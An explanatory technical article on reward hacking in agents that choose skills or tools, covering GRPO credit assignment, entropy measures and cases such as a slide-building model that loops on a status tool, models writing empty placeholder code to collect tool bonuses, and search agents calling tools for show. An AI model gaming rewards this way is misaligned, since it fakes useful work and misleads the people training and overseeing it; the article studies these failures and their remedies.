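# Reward hacking in policies that choose skills: collapse to trivial actions, and what entropy and diversity bonuses do about it

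## Agents that choose skills, and the ways the choice can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, to increase the total reward. In the simplest agents, an action is a single small move, such as one motor command. Other agents also make larger choices by picking a skill, which may be a tool, an instruction file or a sub-policy that runs for many steps. The part of the policy that picks the skill is called the selector.

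Designers can seldom compute the reward they really want, so they use a proxy reward that they can compute. A simple example is a success-rate reward, which the agent receives whenever a chosen skill reports success. The agent may then drift towards whatever succeeds most easily, useful or not, until it picks the same skill in almost every situation, a failure called selection collapse. Two common countermeasures are an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many choices, and a diversity bonus, which rewards skills or outputs that differ from one another. Whether either helps depends on what went wrong, and several different faults produce similar behaviour.

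### Three selectors

The four-legged robot in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) has separately trained policies for skills such as walking, climbing onto boxes up to a metre high, and crouching under obstacles. A navigation policy chooses among them. At each decision point, it receives the goal's position, the time left, the robot's own motion and a compressed description of the terrain. It assigns a probability to every skill, picks one, and gives that skill a local target. A single policy can also both choose and perform the skills. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), one policy uses depth images and a velocity command to switch between ordinary locomotion and whole-body manoeuvres. It learns when to switch by training on task reward, without explicit skill labels.

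A language model that uses tools chooses a tool by writing a call that names it. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) separates the decision to call a tool from the execution of the call, for models that solve mathematical problems. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained a model to build slide decks with tools, and late in one run the model settled on a status tool that always reports success.

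The newest kind of selector chooses which instruction files to read. Public libraries now hold thousands of these files for agents, far more than fit into a model's context. *SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a list of 16 files per task, showing only their names and one-line descriptions until the agent chose which to open. One file held instructions written for the task and checked to solve it, five covered neighbouring topics but were functionally wrong, and the other ten came from a public library, half of them relevant and half not. The agent could read any number of files or none, and whatever it read shaped everything it did afterwards.

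### Options and the training signal

Classical reinforcement learning has a formal vocabulary for the first of these cases. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I marks the states in which the option may start, π is the sub-policy that picks actions while it runs, and β gives the probability that it ends in each state. For a climbing option, I might cover positions in front of a box, and β would jump to 1 once the robot stood on top. The selector is a high-level policy μ(o | s), the probability of choosing option o in state s. Under the simplest scheme, call-and-return, the selector picks an option, the sub-policy runs until β ends it, and only then does the selector choose again, so that a handful of decisions can replace hundreds of small steps. (If training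 also adjusts β, options may shrink to a single step, which defeats the purpose.)

Tools fit this definition fairly well, since program code can serve as the sub-policy and a tool ends when it returns. Instruction files fit less well, because nothing marks when a file stops influencing the agent.

To train the selector, policy-gradient methods follow the slope of the expected total reward J. Written for options, the formula is

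$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_o \nabla \mu(o \mid s)\, q(s,o)$$

where d(s) measures how often the agent reaches state s and q(s, o) is the total reward it can expect after choosing o there. Each step along this slope shifts probability towards the options with the higher q. Because the probabilities in a state always add up to 1, subtracting the same baseline from every q(s, o) leaves the slope unchanged. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage: how much better a choice did than the baseline. Note that q contains whatever reward the designer computes. If that is a proxy, the selector climbs the proxy.

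The language-model projects above all estimate the advantage with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the current model makes G attempts, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An outcome reward is one reward for the result of the whole task. It gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, whether the token is one of the few that name a skill or one of the thousands in the work that follows.

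Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a prompt, and two succeed with a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The successes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65, because the spread in the denominator is smaller. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, which produce larger advantages. When all eight attempts get the same reward, the advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the model learns nothing from the task reward on that prompt. With only two attempts, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, so a difference of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a difference of 1, even if the 0.01 is only a small reward for a call that went through.

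Two further terms often enter the objective. Entropy measures how widely the selector spreads its choices in a given state:

$$H(\mu(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_o \mu(o \mid s) \log \mu(o \mid s)$$

With three skills at probability one third each, the entropy is log 3, about 1.10. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is about 0.11, and at complete certainty it is 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

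$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid s) \log \frac{\mu(o \mid s)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid s)}$$

In the standard objective given by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) in *RAGEN-2*, the policy maximises its expected advantage, minus a coefficient times the KL divergence, plus another coefficient times the entropy. Neither the KL term nor the entropy term depends on whether the task succeeded. The KL coefficient varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Li and colleagues used 0.00003, and *Learning to Present* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* left the KL penalty out.

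### Reward hacking

In ordinary usage, an agent hacks its reward when it finds an effective but unintended way to obtain it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three reappearing targets, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, where the score was a proxy for progress towards a distant goal, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Both cases look much like a selector that has found an easy skill.

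Papers differ on how broadly they define reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, limits the term to exploits of the mechanism that measures success, such as tampering with a test script. Across 13 tool-using language models, the paper found such exploits in between 0% and 13.9% of runs. Dharna and colleagues also include behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules. The broader definition is a better fit for agents that choose skills, since an agent can repeat a harmless status check without breaking a rule or tampering with anything.

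Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a set of policies, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected totals under two reward functions, one the true reward and the other the proxy. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

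This means that some change of policy improves one total and worsens the other. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, at least when each policy is a fixed list of rooms.

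Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies include every way of assigning probabilities to actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. The same restriction applies when considering only nearly deterministic policies, or only policies that score well on the proxy. But for a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that does neither.

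The definition's own authors call it arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if any harmful improvement exists, whether or not training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hackability relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, so that it looks like a reasonable target. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition as a formula and describes it as less strict than the 2022 one.

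### Three skills with invented numbers

A small example shows the difference. An agent has three skills: checking the status of its work, searching for information, and writing the result. The numbers in the table are invented. The true value is an average per choice, over both successes and failures.

| Skill | Rate of reported success | True value per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Status check | 0.95 | 0 |
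| Search | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Write the result | 0.40 | 0.8 |

A success-rate reward that gives 1 for each reported success ranks the status check first, the search second and writing last, which is the reverse of their true order. A selector that picks all three equally often averages 0.65 per choice on this proxy reward and about 0.47 in true value. If it always picks the status check instead, the proxy reward rises to 0.95 and the true value falls to 0. This change of policy meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

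Judging by these three skills alone, no competent designer would adopt this proxy, because its average rewards and the true values have a correlation of about −0.99 for the selector that picks evenly. But suppose half of an untrained model's calls are malformed and score zero on both scales, while the other half divide evenly among the three skills. The correlation over all calls is then about +0.31. Rewarding success now looks sensible, and at first it is, since it teaches the model to write valid calls. The trouble starts once the malformed calls have gone and only the ranking of the three skills is left to learn. The model began with a true value of about 0.23 per call, and the policy that maximises the proxy has a true value of 0, so this version also counts as hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

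The example leaves out the state. In a real task, a search is worth more before the writing than after it, and even a status check may sometimes catch an error. But with the table's fixed values, the best selector writes every time, so its entropy is 0. This is not a defect, because a strong preference for one skill is a failure only when another choice would have served the task better.

### Four failures that look alike

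The selector drifts towards the status check because it is exploiting an easy success signal. The fault is in the reward rather than the learning. The selector has found the skill that earns the most reward, and a better learning algorithm would find it sooner. The problem shows up as a proxy that rises while the true value falls.

A selector may instead never learn which skill fits, even when the reward is exactly right and has no loophole to exploit. Li and colleagues describe how this happens when a single task result sets the advantage for every token. If the agent opens the correct file but does the later work badly, the choice of file is penalized too. In the small example, a well-judged search would lose probability because the writing after it failed. The selector's choices then stay close to what they were before training, or drift without improving.

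Early commitment has a different cause, and can occur even when the reward equals the true value and each choice receives its own credit. Suppose the first few attempts at writing turn out badly by chance while the first searches go well. The selector shifts towards searching, so it samples writing less often and gathers less of the evidence that would correct the first impression. It may end up searching every time, earning 0.6 per choice instead of 0.8. A count of its choices would look the same as for a selector stuck on the status check, with one skill at nearly 100 percent. But here the proxy is the true reward and both are below their maximum, so changing the reward would be the wrong fix.

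The last failure can hide behind healthy-looking variety. Wang and colleagues studied the reasoning text that language-model agents write before they act, and found agents whose text varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the input. They call this template collapse. To separate it from real responsiveness they split the total entropy of the output Z into two parts, where X is the input:

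$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

If Z is the chosen skill and X is the situation, H(Z | X) measures how much the choice still varies when the situation stays the same. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the choice reveals about the situation. Suppose there are three equally common situations, each calling for a different skill. One selector always picks the right skill, and another ignores the situation and picks uniformly at random. Both use each skill a third of the time, so the entropy H(Z) is 1.10 nats for both. The mutual information is also 1.10 nats for the first selector, but it is zero for the second.

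An entropy monitor usually tracks something close to H(Z | X), and the random selector scores better on that measure. Experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Across their runs, Wang and colleagues found that one estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the entropy measures had weak negative correlations, between −0.11 and −0.14. They also note that falling entropy may only mean that the model has specialised. These figures are for reasoning text, and it is an open question whether they hold for choosing skills.

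Mutual information also can't always distinguish good selectors from bad ones. A selector that always checks the status and one that always writes both have zero entropy and zero mutual information. With the values in the table, the first has no value and the second is the best possible selector, and only measuring the true value can tell them apart.

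## How rewards for tool calls favour easy, empty or no calls

The status check in the invented example has a real counterpart in *Learning to Present* (March 2026), whose model learned to build slide decks from business briefs. A few hundred training steps later, the model had stopped making slides and did little except check the state of its deck. Training gave it a small reward for every successful call. Other teams have rewarded models for using tools at all, or for using them sparingly, and those models also found ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

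### A deck with no slides

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, has about 7.6 billion parameters and could call 14 tools. Some search the web or write an outline, others create and edit slides, and one finalises the deck. Another, review_deck, returns the current state of the deck without changing anything, and it reports success even when there are no slides.

An episode allowed up to 35 calls. The reward after each call was the change in the deck's quality, a weighted score between 0 and 1 that covers structure, rendering, appearance, content and whether another language model could reconstruct the original brief from the slides alone. A successful call added 0.01 to the reward, a failed call subtracted 0.02, and successfully finalising the deck added 0.1.

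The model was trained with GRPO, with two attempts per prompt and no KL penalty. The longest run took 1,000 steps on material from 48 expert demonstrations.

| Checkpoint | Average training reward | Deck quality | Decks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.544 | 70.8% |
| Step 200 | −0.655 (steps 150–199) | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| Step 300 | −0.375 (steps 250–299) | 0 | 0% |
| Step 1,000 | −0.13 to −0.08 (from step 500) | 0 | 0% |

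At step 200, the model's decks reached 91.2 percent of the quality of those by Claude Opus 4.6, the much larger model that had produced the demonstrations. At step 300, it made two productive calls at the start of an episode and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called review_deck on all 35 turns, made no slides, and collected a reward of 35 × 0.01 = 0.35.

The training reward kept rising while this happened, so the run would have looked healthy to anyone watching only that curve. The authors first took the wide spread of rewards around step 300 for healthy variety, but when they tested the checkpoint, they found that the spread came from leftover behaviour of the base model. One of their suggestions for future runs is to stop when the reward levels off. That rule would have stopped this run too late, because the reward was still climbing steeply between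 steps 200 and 300 and flattened only around step 400.

They name three causes: the lack of a KL penalty, a bonus of 0.01 that made risk-free tools attractive, and the use of two attempts per prompt, which reduced every comparison to a win or a loss. A single run can't separate their effects, because all three conditions held throughout and no other run changed just one of them. A smaller run on three demonstrations also survived to step 200, but it ended there, and the larger run was still healthy at that step. A KL penalty would have held the model closer to its starting point, though a small one might only have delayed the collapse.

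The paper describes its step reward as potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in some measure of the state and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The quality term fits this description, so a loop that leaves the deck as it was gets no reward from that term. But the 0.01 depends on the call and not on the state of the deck, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the loop adds up to 0.35.

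The looping model's total of 0.35 is still far below what the step-200 model would have earned by the same rules. That model used about 22 calls per deck and would have scored roughly 1: about 0.72 for quality, nearly 0.1 for finalising, and another 0.2 if most of its calls succeeded. If training had maximised the environment's reward over whole episodes, the step-200 model should have beaten the looping one easily. It probably didn't because GRPO used a score with different penalties.

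### When a sure success beats a useful call

GRPO gave −1 to an attempt whose call failed, and −2 to one whose output did not parse as a call at all. Both are far harsher than the environment's 0.02. Suppose that a failure costs *c*, that a productive call pays *g* when it works, and that a status check always pays 0.01. If the productive call works with probability *p*, it has the higher expected reward when

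$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > 0.01, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c + 0.01}{c + g}$$

The table gives the success rate that a productive call must exceed.

| Reward for a productive success (*g*) | Failure costs 1 | Failure costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 3% |

With the environment's mild penalty, writing a slide is worth trying even if it usually fails. With GRPO's penalty, a call that gains 0.1 has to succeed 92 percent of the time to be worth trying. A gain of 0.1 is realistic if the score counts only what the call adds, because the step-200 decks had seven slides on average and a quality of 0.724, or about 0.1 per slide. The model's success rate was far below 92 percent. Its average reward just before step 200 was −0.655, which, with penalties of 1 and 2, means that at least about a third of its attempts failed or did not parse.

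With two attempts per prompt, however, GRPO uses only which one scores higher, so it does not quite train on expected reward. One attempt might check the status while the other writes a slide. If a working slide scores higher than the check, by any margin, training favours writing on average as soon as it works more than half the time, regardless of the size of the penalty. The paper lists this reduction to wins and losses as a cause of the collapse, but in this case it would have lowered the success rate that productive calls need from 92 percent to 50.

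If a working slide and a status check earn the same reward, writing a slide can at best match the check, and it earns less whenever the slide fails. Even at a 99 percent success rate, writing therefore earns less on average.

The training log suggests that they did score the same. The paper describes the GRPO score as positive for successful actions, yet the highest average reward in the log is 0.000, which the paper attributes to successful review_deck calls. A bonus of 0.01 should have shown up as 0.010. Every minimum and maximum in the log is also a multiple of 1/16 after rounding, as expected for averages over 16 attempts if each attempt scored −2, −1 or exactly 0. This is an inference from the log, not a finding of the paper. If it is right, the penalty for failure was enough to make the safest tool the best one, and removing the 0.01 bonus would not have fixed the run.

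It would also explain why the run started so well. The average reward was −0.953 at the beginning, so roughly half of the attempts or more must have been failing. A score that only punishes failure was useful then because it pushed the model to write calls that work. After that, the model could improve its score only by reducing the remaining risk of failure, and the way to remove that risk was to stop making slides.

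The paper recommends an explicit penalty for calling a tool that reports status without changing anything, or a smaller reward with each repeat. It did not test either. A penalty would at least break a tie in favour of writing slides. If a status check scores −0.05 and a working slide scores 0, writing becomes more likely whenever it works more than half the time. Too large a penalty would discourage the reviews that catch real errors. Diminishing rewards partly avoid this, since the first review of a finished deck keeps its full value.

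### Paying for tool use

Some models have the opposite problem and don't use their tools, which tempts designers to reward tool use directly. *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model that could write Python code to crop an image or measure something in it. The model was first trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Early in training it occasionally tried to write code, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. It gradually stopped writing code and answered directly after brief reasoning. The break-even formula predicts this, because using a tool that mostly fails earns less reward than answering without it.

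The team then added a bonus for writing code. At first, the model produced correct, runnable programs. With further training, it settled into writing exactly one block of code per query, which usually contained only placeholder comments.

*CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trick with the same kind of bonus and gives an example. The model correctly answers 5, then adds a block of Python containing only a comment that the task needs no code. Like review_deck for slides, this call cannot fail, because Python runs a file of comments without an error. The log therefore records a tool success rate of 1.0.

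A model may also do real work but pick only the easiest part of it. *Kevin* (2025), a model for writing GPU code, fused only the simple operators, merging the easy steps of a computation into one program and leaving the difficult ones alone. A check for empty code would not catch this, because the code runs and does something.

Rewards for restraint go wrong in their own way. ScienceOne AI built *S1-VL* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters that answers scientific questions about images and can process the images with code as it reasons. The designers wanted to discourage redundant calls. Their original reward was

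$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

where r_acc is 1 for a correct answer, r_con measures whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer and with the processed image, and r_tool measures efficiency. The efficiency score was full for zero calls or one call, and it fell from the second call onwards. During training the model stopped using tools altogether.

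The efficiency term gave the full 0.2 for either zero calls or one, but the consistency term favoured zero. If the model cropped an image, a judge checked whether the crop contained enough information to answer the question, and a bad crop lowered the score. An answer without a crop skipped this check, so only the useful action carried a risk, as with the slide-making agent.

Agents that search for information can earn high training rewards by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, even though their reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and describes two forms. An agent may overuse a single tool, or a fixed template of calls that reliably satisfies the format rules. Or it may call tools for show, so that replacing the search results would change neither its reasoning nor its answer. Failed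 code produces an error message, so it is easier to notice than an ignored search, especially when the model already knew the answer. A reward that scores only the format and the answer is enough to produce tool-call hacking, even without a bonus for calls.

Their evidence for overuse is the entropy of the tool distribution during training, divided by its maximum so that 1 means equal use of all tools. The entropy fell for DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent rewarded only for format and answers. This alone is weak evidence, because the measure pools all the calls of a training step, and an agent that has learned which tool is best for its training questions would produce the same curve. A better test is to add a tool that is useless for the task. When they did this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher's score dropped from 38.9 to 31.8, so its choice of tools was at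 least fragile.

### Paying only when the answer is right

The simplest repair is gating: the bonus for a tool call counts only if the task itself came out right. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model that compares two long answers to a question and picks the better one. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before it decides. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

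R_EM is 1 if the model picks the correct verdict and 0 otherwise, R_tool is 1 if it chooses a suitable search tool, and λ is 0.5. The sign function makes the tool reward count only when the verdict is correct. The total reward for a correct verdict is 1.5 with a suitable search tool and 1 without one, while a wrong verdict gets 0 even with a suitable tool.

The team also trained versions with other rewards. With only R_EM, the model avoided the search tools, wrote shorter responses and performed noticeably worse. With the tool reward but no gate, it searched excessively in both training and evaluation. The gated version avoided both problems. Doubling λ to 1 made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

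GRPO's normalisation helps to explain these results. Suppose the model makes five attempts at a question it always gets wrong, and uses a suitable search tool in two of them. Without the gate, those two score 0.5 and the others 0, which gives advantages of about +1.22 and −0.82. Training then pushes the model hard towards searching, although no attempt was right. With the gate, all five score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

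If the model always gets a question right, the two attempts that searched still score 1.5 under the gate, and the other three score 1. The advantages are again +1.22 and −0.82, whether λ is 0.5 or 1, because the normalisation cancels the size of the bonus. So on easy questions, the gated bonus is the only difference between the attempts' rewards, and the normalisation inflates it to full strength. The gate has moved the pressure to call the tool from questions that the model can't answer to questions for which it may not need the tool.

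Giving a tool-call bonus only when the answer is correct prevents it from rewarding failed work, but empty code blocks can still earn it because this condition doesn't test whether the tool contributed to the answer. Song and colleagues tested a bonus of this kind, which rewards successful tool executions only when the answer is accurate. In their example, the model has the right answer, so a code block containing only comments earns the bonus as well. Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average number of turns from 1.42 to 2.26 compared with rewards for accuracy and format alone, while average accuracy fell from 66.8 to 65.6 percent.

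Hu and colleagues' R_tool rewards calling the right tool, not just making any call that runs. The right tool is fairly clear in their setup, which has three search engines for three subject areas, but in most tasks it isn't known in advance. Their comparison also rests mainly on training curves and doesn't count how much the ungated model over-searched.

### Changing the price of a call

After *S1-VL* stopped making tool calls, its designers changed the reward. The efficiency score is now 0 for no calls and highest for one call, then falls along a cosine curve to 0 at eight calls. They also added a bonus for making at least one call. The efficiency score and the bonus each have a weight of 0.1. These changes stopped the collapse, and the reward became steadier.

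Together, however, the two terms give 0 for no calls, 0.2 for one call, about 0.195 for two and still 0.1 for eight. Making one call therefore maximises their sum on every question, whether or not the image needs processing. The model in *DeepEyesV2* also converged to one call per question when it wrote its placeholder comments. The check on the cropped image lowers the reward for a useless call here, but the revised reward still replaces a preference for no calls with a preference for one.

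The description is also inconsistent about wrong answers. According to the text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but the formula has no such rule. Under the formula, a wrong answer with one call and perfectly consistent reasoning earns 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, as much as a correct answer with neither. It is unclear which version the training used. The final stage of training, which used the revised reward, raised accuracy on a benchmark of high-resolution images from 86.4 to 91.4 percent. That gain is for the whole stage, so it doesn't measure what the revision contributed.

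A fixed price is bound to be wrong for some questions, and Song and colleagues let it depend on difficulty instead. They measure difficulty by μ, the share of attempts at a question that give the correct answer, and multiply the tool reward by

$$d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(0.5 - \mu)}} - 0.2$$

When no attempt is correct, d is about 0.68, so successful calls earn a large bonus. As more attempts succeed, d shrinks, crossing zero when about 85 percent are correct and reaching −0.08 when all are, at which point using the tool slightly lowers the reward. This directly addresses the weakness of the plain gate, because the bonus disappears on the questions where it was the only reward left to gain. With the constant 0.2 removed, d could no longer turn negative, and the model made substantially more calls for about the same accuracy.

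The full reward reached an average accuracy of 68.1 percent, compared with 66.8 for rewarding accuracy and format alone and 65.6 for the gated bonus. But the formula still counts any call that runs without an error as successful, and it multiplies d by the share of successful calls. A block of comments runs without an error, so it would still earn a reward on a hard question, at half the rate if the answer were wrong.

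One part of the same reward can only lower the total. It subtracts 0.5 for each failed execution and adds nothing for a successful one, so an agent can avoid the penalty but can't gain reward by repeating a call. Without this part, the share of code that ran successfully fell from 0.99 to 0.91. *Lean4AgenticRL*, a project for the Lean 4 proof assistant, similarly deducts reward for empty commands and adds none for other commands in its checks.

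An agent can avoid empty calls by making no calls at all, so the rest of the reward has to give it a reason to call the tool. A check also catches only the kinds of empty call that its designer thought of. A program that prints a single number may pass, though it is no more useful than a comment. Penalties for failure also push the selector towards actions that never fail, as happened with the slide-making agent. If the reward penalises failed actions but not useless ones, the model may learn to review an empty deck.

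### Teaching the tools first

All these remedies change the reward for a call, but Hong and colleagues instead changed how often calls succeed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained their model on worked examples from stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept only examples with a correct final answer and code that ran without errors. This raises p in the break-even formula. A model that already writes working code has less incentive to stop, and may need no bonus to continue.

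They then dropped the bonus and rewarded only accuracy and format. The average number of calls fell during training, but this time not to zero, and it still varied widely from question to question. The model cropped images for questions about fine visual detail, did arithmetic for mathematics, and searched for questions that needed outside knowledge. This training raised accuracy above that of the model trained only on the worked examples, from 47.1 to 52.7 percent on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, and from 56.8 to 63.7 percent on MMSearch, which tests searching.

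This is probably the cleanest result of the group, since the reward has no bonus for tool use and leaves little to exploit except the answer check. However, the good behaviour depends heavily on having training questions for which each tool is needed. For the reinforcement-learning stage, the team kept questions that the base model rarely answered correctly but could solve with tools. On such questions, rewarding the answer indirectly rewards useful tool calls. When the team trained on perception questions only, the MMSearch score fell to 52.6 percent, below its starting point. The team also never combined the warm-up with the old bonus, so it is unknown whether good coding habits would survive when empty blocks are rewarded. The model without a warm-up had also written working code for a while before it switched to comments.

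Warm-up also has to teach the model when not to use a tool. *S1-VL* took worked examples in which the image processing was valid but contributed nothing to the answer, and removed the processing steps while keeping the reasoning, so that the model would also see questions solved without tools. Without this step, the model called tools on questions that needed none. Its accuracy was 51.4 percent instead of 58.4 on a medical benchmark, and 34.7 instead of 42.5 on a test of classifying galaxies. These figures come from the model before any reinforcement learning, so it learned the unneeded calls by copying the worked examples, not from a reward.

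### Rewarding evidence that the agent used

Gating does not show whether the tool's output made any difference, which Ma and colleagues try to measure directly. Their agent can search the web, read web pages, and query a local collection or a knowledge graph. Each result has an identifier. Before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the identifiers of those it relies on.

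The total reward is the average of three rewards. The first, for citations, gives +1 for each step whose declaration is well formed, consistent and cites only items that exist, and −1 otherwise. The second tests the declaration by changing the evidence. If the agent declared the results helpful, the training software replaces the cited passages with text on unrelated topics and rewards the fall in the probability of "yes", so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives 0.6. If the agent declared them unhelpful, the software adds a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability. An agent that says "yes" whatever the evidence gains nothing from this test. The third reward is for the final answer. Early in training it depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and as accuracy improves it depends more on whether the answer is correct.

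On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the agent scored 67.2 and 78.0 percent, while DeepResearcher, retrained with the same tools, scored 61.7 and 67.4. Adding the useless tool to the biomedical test lowered the agent's score by less than 2 points, from 45.6 to 43.9, compared with a 7-point drop for DeepResearcher.

The new agent also first trained on worked examples from GPT-5. After this initial training alone, it scored only 45.5 and 41.9 percent on the two question sets, so the examples can't account for the whole gain. But no run combined them with the ordinary format and answer rewards, so some of the gain may still come from the examples.

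The tampering test measures only the probability of a single word in the declaration, so an agent could learn to judge its evidence correctly and still answer from memory. The support score does not fully prevent this, because good evidence also supports an answer the model already knew. Computation also limits how many steps can be tested. The main experiments tampered with only one step per attempt, although testing two made training more stable and improved final performance. The method also needs tools that return text worth citing. A slide editor returns only a one-line confirmation, so the designer still has to measure what the call did to the deck.

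## Why a reward for the whole task trains the choice of skill poorly

If the only reward is for the finished task, a status check or an empty block of code earns nothing by itself. But the model then has to use a single result to learn both how to choose a skill and how to do the work that follows. Li and colleagues found that the choice gets very little usable credit this way, and they named the problem selector credit starvation.

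### An audit of 12,800 attempts

Their evidence comes from a completed training run in which a 9-billion-parameter model chose among 16 instruction files per task and received a reward only for the result. Training took 100 steps, with 128 attempts per step and eight per prompt. Afterwards, the team recomputed the GRPO advantage of each of the 12,800 attempts and located the tokens that name a file whenever the model opened one.

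They first measured how much the tokens naming the file count in the loss. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage and the loss averages over them, so a passage counts in proportion to its length. The tokens naming the file make up a median of 0.14 percent of an attempt, or about one token in 700. Their share of the gradient can differ, because a token that the model was almost certain to write contributes hardly any gradient. Much routine text is like that, so an uncertain choice between 16 similar names probably accounts for more than 0.14 percent of the gradient.

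In nearly two in five of the attempts that opened the correct file, poor later work made the advantage negative, so the correct choice received negative credit. Among the longest attempts, this happened more than half the time.

Yet the choice affects whether the model succeeds. Among attempts at the same task by the same version of the model, those that opened the correct file succeeded 11.2 percentage points more often. Those attempts may also have been better in other ways, since nobody assigned the files at random. But when the team took the model from before reinforcement learning and listed only the correct file for it, its success rate rose from 37.1 to 48.2 percent, almost the same difference.

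Counting negative advantages overstates the problem. Suppose five of eight attempts open the correct file and two of them succeed, while the other three open a wrong file and fail. The two successes have an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. Three of the five correct choices are penalised, but the average advantage of a correct choice is still about +0.35, against −0.58 for a wrong one, so training favours the correct file on average. However, the result of any single attempt also depends on luck in the later work, and training needs many attempts to average that out. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the difference in average advantage with its random variation, is therefore a better measure. In the audit, this ratio also collapsed as attempts grew longer.

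### Why longer attempts make it worse

A file's name takes the same few tokens however long the task is, so its share of the loss shrinks as more work follows it. Its share in the longest attempts in the audit was about a seventh of its share in the shortest.

The direction of the credit gets worse on longer tasks because they leave more room for later mistakes. If each later step works 98 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a correct choice leads to success 82 percent of the time when 10 steps follow and 55 percent when 30 do. The extra failures have nothing to do with the file. In the audit, the benefit of choosing correctly did not decline with task length.

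However, some attempts may be long because they are failing, since an agent in difficulty tries more things. Sorting attempts by length would then put many failures in the longest group even if length itself did no harm. The audit doesn't separate this effect from any harm length does.

Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, argue that the problem depends less on task length than on decision density (ρ), the fraction of turns whose actions affect the final reward. The other turns add noise to the training signal but no information. Under their assumptions, crediting each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio over crediting the whole attempt by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ. If the share of turns that matter falls from one in four to one in a hundred, that factor becomes five times larger. Their simulation, which set ρ exactly, reproduced this scaling almost perfectly.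 Crediting the whole attempt should therefore work much better on a long task with many real decisions than on one with a single important choice and a long stretch of routine calls.

### Separate credit for the choice

SkillGate, the method that Li and colleagues propose, trains the choice and the work with different signals. It removes every call that opens a file from the ordinary outcome loss, so the task's result can't count for or against the choice. The tokens naming the file get their own advantage instead. Each act *a* of opening a file gets a score *u*(*a*), which is 1 if the attempt opened a single file and that file was the correct one. In every other case the score is 0. The selector advantage compares this score with the average over all the files opened in the group of attempts at one prompt:

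$$A_{\text{selector}}(a) = u(a) - \bar{u}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{u(a_1) + u(a_2) + \dots + u(a_n)}{n}$$

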